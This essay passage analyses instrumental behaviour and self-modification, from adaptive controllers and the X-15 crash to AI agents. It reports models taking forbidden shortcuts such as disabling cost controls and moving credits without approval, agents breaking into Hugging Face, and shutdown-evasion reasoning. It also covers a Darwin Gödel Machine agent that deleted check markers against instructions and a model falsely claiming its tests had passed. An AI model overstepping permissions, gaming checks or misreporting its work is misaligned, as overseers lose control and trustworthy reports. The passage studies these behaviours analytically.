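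Their own tests use seven more ordinary tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the model has to save the results of a training run that is about to end because of cost limits. It can export them and request an extension, or disable the cost controls. In another, it can cover a budget shortfall by moving credits from another team without the required approval. A program checks what the model did, so the result doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

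Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, taking it in 17% of their runs, while the other eight models took it in about 2% of theirs. These rates include two conditions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so not every case was a violation.

The clearest effect came from blocking the official procedure, so that the model could complete the task only by taking the forbidden shortcut. This raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models seem to have responded to whether the shortcut was necessary, as the third condition requires. However, a model that simply tries approaches until one works, like Ashby's homeostat, would also reach the shortcut more often when the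 official procedure fails. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use "instrumental" to label the type of action and don't claim to know its cause.

Such systems can also seek information for instrumental reasons. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the AI evaluation group METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation scored them.

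If training towards an objective generally produced instrumental behaviour, more training should produce more of it. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model, from 16 stages of its training. They gave each version the same 76 prompts, on subjects such as evading shutdown and self-replication. A second language model judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning.

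| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and reinforcement learning eventually brought the rate below where it started. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 36% after training on example answers to 22% at the end. The height of the peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The test measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do with access to a real off-switch.

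The three conditions make the eventual fall less surprising. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems. Avoiding shutdown doesn't make a solution more correct, so there was no obvious reason for training to favour it. The conditions don't explain the earlier rise, which may have come from changes in how the model wrote about such subjects. A stronger test would train two copies of a model on long tasks during which somebody might really switch them off. It would reward one copy for finishing the task and the other only for its work up to the stop, then check whether they treat the switch differently.

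## What changes when a system can rewrite its own parameters, program or goal

Omohundro's list of drives includes protecting one's goals from change. That drive could matter only in a system whose goals its own actions can change, and none of the six test machines is like this. Some other systems can edit their own programs, and in principle a system might alter four things about itself:

- *Gains*: the numbers in its control law, such as how far to open a valve for each centimetre of error.
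- *Structure*: the form of the law or program, for instance by adding a second sensor or a term for delay.
- *Learning rule*: the procedure that makes the other changes, such as the estimator in a self-tuning regulator.
- *Objective*: what counts as success, such as the level that a tank should have.

The boundaries between parameters, program and goal aren't sharp. For example, setting a gain to zero can disconnect a sensor, which also changes the system's structure. An engineer can judge a new gain or estimator by whether the system does better at the same task. But a new objective changes the standard, so the system may do better by the new standard and worse by the old one.

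### Why a model-reference controller keeps its reference

A model-reference controller changes only its gains. In an example from Åström's slides, the plant is dy/dt = −ay + bu, and the designers want it to behave like the model

dy_m/dt = −a_m y_m + b_m r,

where r is the command. The controller applies u = θ₁r − θ₂y, and its adjustment mechanism changes θ₁ and θ₂ to reduce the error e = y − y_m. If a is 1, b is 0.5, and a_m and b_m are both 2, the right gains are θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2, which make the plant's equation identical to the model's.

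Making the model as sluggish as the plant would also eliminate the error, but the controller can't do this because none of its equations changes the model's constants, a_m and b_m.

Suppose a designer removed this protection and let the MIT rule, which moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the squared error, adjust the model too. In the simplest case, the plant multiplies the command by θ, which starts at 1, and the model multiplies it by a number that starts at 2. If both adjust at the same speed, θ rises and the model's number falls until they meet at 1.5. The error is then zero, but the output is a quarter smaller than the designer wanted, because lowering the standard reduces the error just as improving the performance does.

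### The X-15 crash

Self-adjustment can be dangerous even if the objective stays fixed. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. It was the only X-15 with an adaptive control system, Honeywell's MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace flight to have killed the crew of a vehicle with such a system.

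NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 control system raised its gain until the control loop was close to instability and began to oscillate slightly, and lowered the gain if the oscillation grew too large. This mattered most during descent, when denser air makes the control surfaces more effective and the right gain falls. The system flew 65 times, and NASA considered the X-15 that carried it superior to the other two for flights out of the atmosphere.

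However, the gain changer responded only to oscillations within a certain frequency band. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and hide these oscillations. The gain changer then detected too little oscillation and raised the gain beyond the stable value. The real oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, and then sustained itself. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one could leave no control over the other. On two flights, pilots briefly lost roll control this way.

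The fatal flight began to go wrong a minute after launch, when a motor in a wingtip experiment started arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes what followed. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin. After three turns, it came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, and 17 seconds after that, the aircraft began to break up.

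Barshi and his co-authors conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they also blame factors other than the controller: nobody had required environmental tests of the experiment's equipment, the main instrument had two easily confused modes, and ground control kept telling Adams the flight looked good. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Åström gives a different cause in his slides, that the logic did not increase the gain fast enough. This is hard to reconcile with NASA's account, in which the danger came from too much gain.

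In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near its peak altitude and began to spin, while the adaptive gains oscillated. The MH-96 could adjust only one gain per axis, which was not enough to compensate for a sudden weakness on one side.

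They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that adjusts several parameters and has a proof of stability. When a control surface reaches its limit, some of the error arises because the surface can't move further, so that part isn't evidence of whether the parameters are right. The new controller calculates that part, subtracts it, and adapts only to the rest. In the simulated failure, it recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

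Dydek and colleagues conclude that modern controllers would have made every X-15 flight safe. One simulated failure is weak support for this. The 80% figure was an assumption, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one recovered before the fatal oscillation began.

### Rohrs's counterexamples

A proof of stability also protects a controller only if the plant meets the proof's assumptions. In 1982, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed how adaptive controllers with such proofs could fail. In their best-known example, the designers believe that the plant is

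dy/dt = −y + 2u.

With feedback u = −ky, this becomes dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y. In the designers' model, a larger positive k always makes a deviation disappear faster. The real plant also has a fast component that the model omits. At about 2.6 cycles per second, this component makes the output lag half a cycle behind the input, so corrections reinforce the deviation. The loop becomes unstable if k exceeds about 17.

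The right gain in this example is only 1, but adaptation can push it much higher. One cause is a small disturbance that never goes away. A standard rule that Åström derives from stability theory changes the feedback gain at the rate γye, where γ sets the speed of adjustment. Since y = y_m + e, this rate equals

γ(y_m e + e²).

If the model's output is constant and the errors average zero, the first term averages zero too. But e² is never negative, so the gain keeps rising for as long as the disturbance lasts. With γ = 1 and an error that swings smoothly by 0.1 in each direction, the gain rises by 0.005 per second on average. At that rate it would go from 1 to 17 in under an hour, and the output might look normal for most of that time, as with bursting.

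The command can cause the same failure without any disturbance. If the command contains a component at 2.6 cycles per second, the plant's output at that frequency moves in the opposite direction. The rule raises the gains to reduce the mismatch, but this makes it worse.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two kinds of remedy. One relies on commands with enough persistent excitation. The other changes the adjustment rule, for instance so that the controller stops adjusting its parameters while the error is no larger than ordinary disturbances would explain.

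In these examples, the gain rises because the adjustment rule keeps operating under conditions where its designers' assumptions no longer hold. The rising gain does not benefit the controller, and explaining the failure does not require attributing a goal to it.

### Agents that can choose their own goals

A planning agent might modify itself because it expects to benefit. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent whose actions each have two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can select almost any policy or utility function at any time.

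What it selects depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas:

- Hedonistic: E[u_next + δV(π_now)]
- Ignorant: E[u_now + δV(π_now)]
- Realistic: E[u_now + δV(π_next)]

Here u_now is the present utility function and u_next is the one the action installs. V(π) is the value of all later steps if the policy π chooses the actions, and δ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

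In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a program. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it plays one game per step, a win is worth 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. It wins 60% of its games if it tries and none if it doesn't. After changing its utility function, it has no reason to try.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | What it does |
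|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it expects the highest possible score in every game. The ignorant agent judges by its present function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing the moves no matter what it types, so it sees no difference between the options and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent also judges by its present function, but it predicts that its later self would stop trying to win. It would get 0.6 from the current game, which its old policy is still playing, and nothing from later games.

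Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy stays optimal by its original utility function. If a new policy would do worse by that function after some possible observation, installing it would lower the expected total utility, so the agent would not choose it. The same argument applies to each later version. The agent may still rewrite itself, perhaps to compute faster, but only in ways that don't harm its original goal. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents.

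So Omohundro's argument for goal protection holds if an agent foresees how a modification would change its behaviour and judges the result by its current goal. In terms of the three conditions for instrumental behaviour, all three agents can affect their goals, but only the realistic agent takes into account the harm a change would do when it chooses a plan.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and it covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to. It also does not rule out the agent tampering with its evidence, for example by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

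A realistic agent isn't necessarily safe either. If its designers made a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix the mistake. If they made it explore more than its utility function justifies, it may modify itself to stop exploring.

A self-tuning regulator doesn't modify itself in this framework, because its fixed update equations count as a single policy. Everitt and colleagues classify Q-learning the same way.

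The regulator would resemble the ignorant agent, however, if its inputs could damage its memory. Suppose any input larger than 1.5 in magnitude overloads the power supply and resets the estimate of the valve's effect to 0.5, when the true effect is −1. Starting from that estimate and a deviation of 1, the regulator applies −2. The deviation becomes 3, the estimate resets, and the regulator applies −6. The deviation triples at every step, and the regulator never retains what it learns, because its formula, u = −y/b̂, has no term for the power supply.

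A dual controller is closer to the realistic agent, because it predicts how its inputs will change its later estimates. But it would predict the resets only if its designers included them in its model. The controller that adjusted its own reference model is more like the hedonistic agent, although it doesn't predict the effects of its changes. It measures its error against its current standard, so lowering the standard reduces the error.

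### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced them with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. This first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high benchmark scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own performance on the benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The modified copy joins the archive if it can still edit code. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance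 of becoming a parent, so a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of bugs to fix in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best one.

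The improvements carried over to another model and another benchmark. Most of the SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers substituted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

Progress soon slowed in a comparison where the original agent wrote all the modifications. This suggests that the modified agents had become better at modifying agents as well as at fixing other software. The system therefore changes its structure and, to some extent, its learning rule. But it can't change the language model's weights, the procedure for choosing parents, or the score.

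More recent systems go further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 system, and the earlier Gödel Agent can also modify the procedure they use to make modifications.

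Self-improving systems can now edit their structure and much of their learning rule. They don't necessarily control their objective, though, because an external program can still select which versions to keep.

### Defeating the check

A system that can't edit its score may still be able to change what the score measures. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in its language model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and result instead of using the tool. In one case, it wrote that all its tests had passed when it had run none.

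To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers into its records whenever it really used a tool. If the model produced those markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2, partly for avoiding imitation and partly for actually using tools.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the records and tried remedies such as deleting fictional tool calls from the text. Another agent reached the maximum score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The check could no longer find any markers, so it reported no problem, but the model could still invent tool calls.

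The agent modified its own code, but in Everitt and colleagues' terms, this looks more like tampering with evidence than changing a goal, because both the utility function and the researchers' scoring program stayed the same. A realistic agent whose only goal was a high score would have had a reason to make this edit, and the theorem about keeping one's goal would not have ruled it out.

It isn't clear that the agent made the edit in order to raise its score. Selection on a flawed score explains why such an agent would score highest, whatever led to the edit. If each modification had a 2% chance of removing the markers by accident, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 150 did so. The agent's comment beside the new code was "Use structured format instead of text markers", which is an ordinary reason for a programmer to tidy records. The researchers had also hidden the checking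 functions from the agent, so it may not have known what removing the markers would do.

Zhang and colleagues, however, found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking functions. This suggests that the edits were related to the score, since otherwise hiding the functions should make little difference. But an agent that can see the functions may also have more opportunities to interfere with them while rewriting nearby code, so this evidence isn't decisive either.

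Selection on a flawed score seems enough to explain this edit. A better test would give many copies of the same agent identical code and visible checking functions, and look only at their first modification, before selection could have any effect. Removing the markers would raise the score for half of the copies and make no difference for the other half. If both groups removed the markers equally often, the edit would probably be ordinary tidying. If the first group removed them much more often, the agents would be using information about the score to decide what to change, and it would be reasonable to say they removed the markers in order to raise it.
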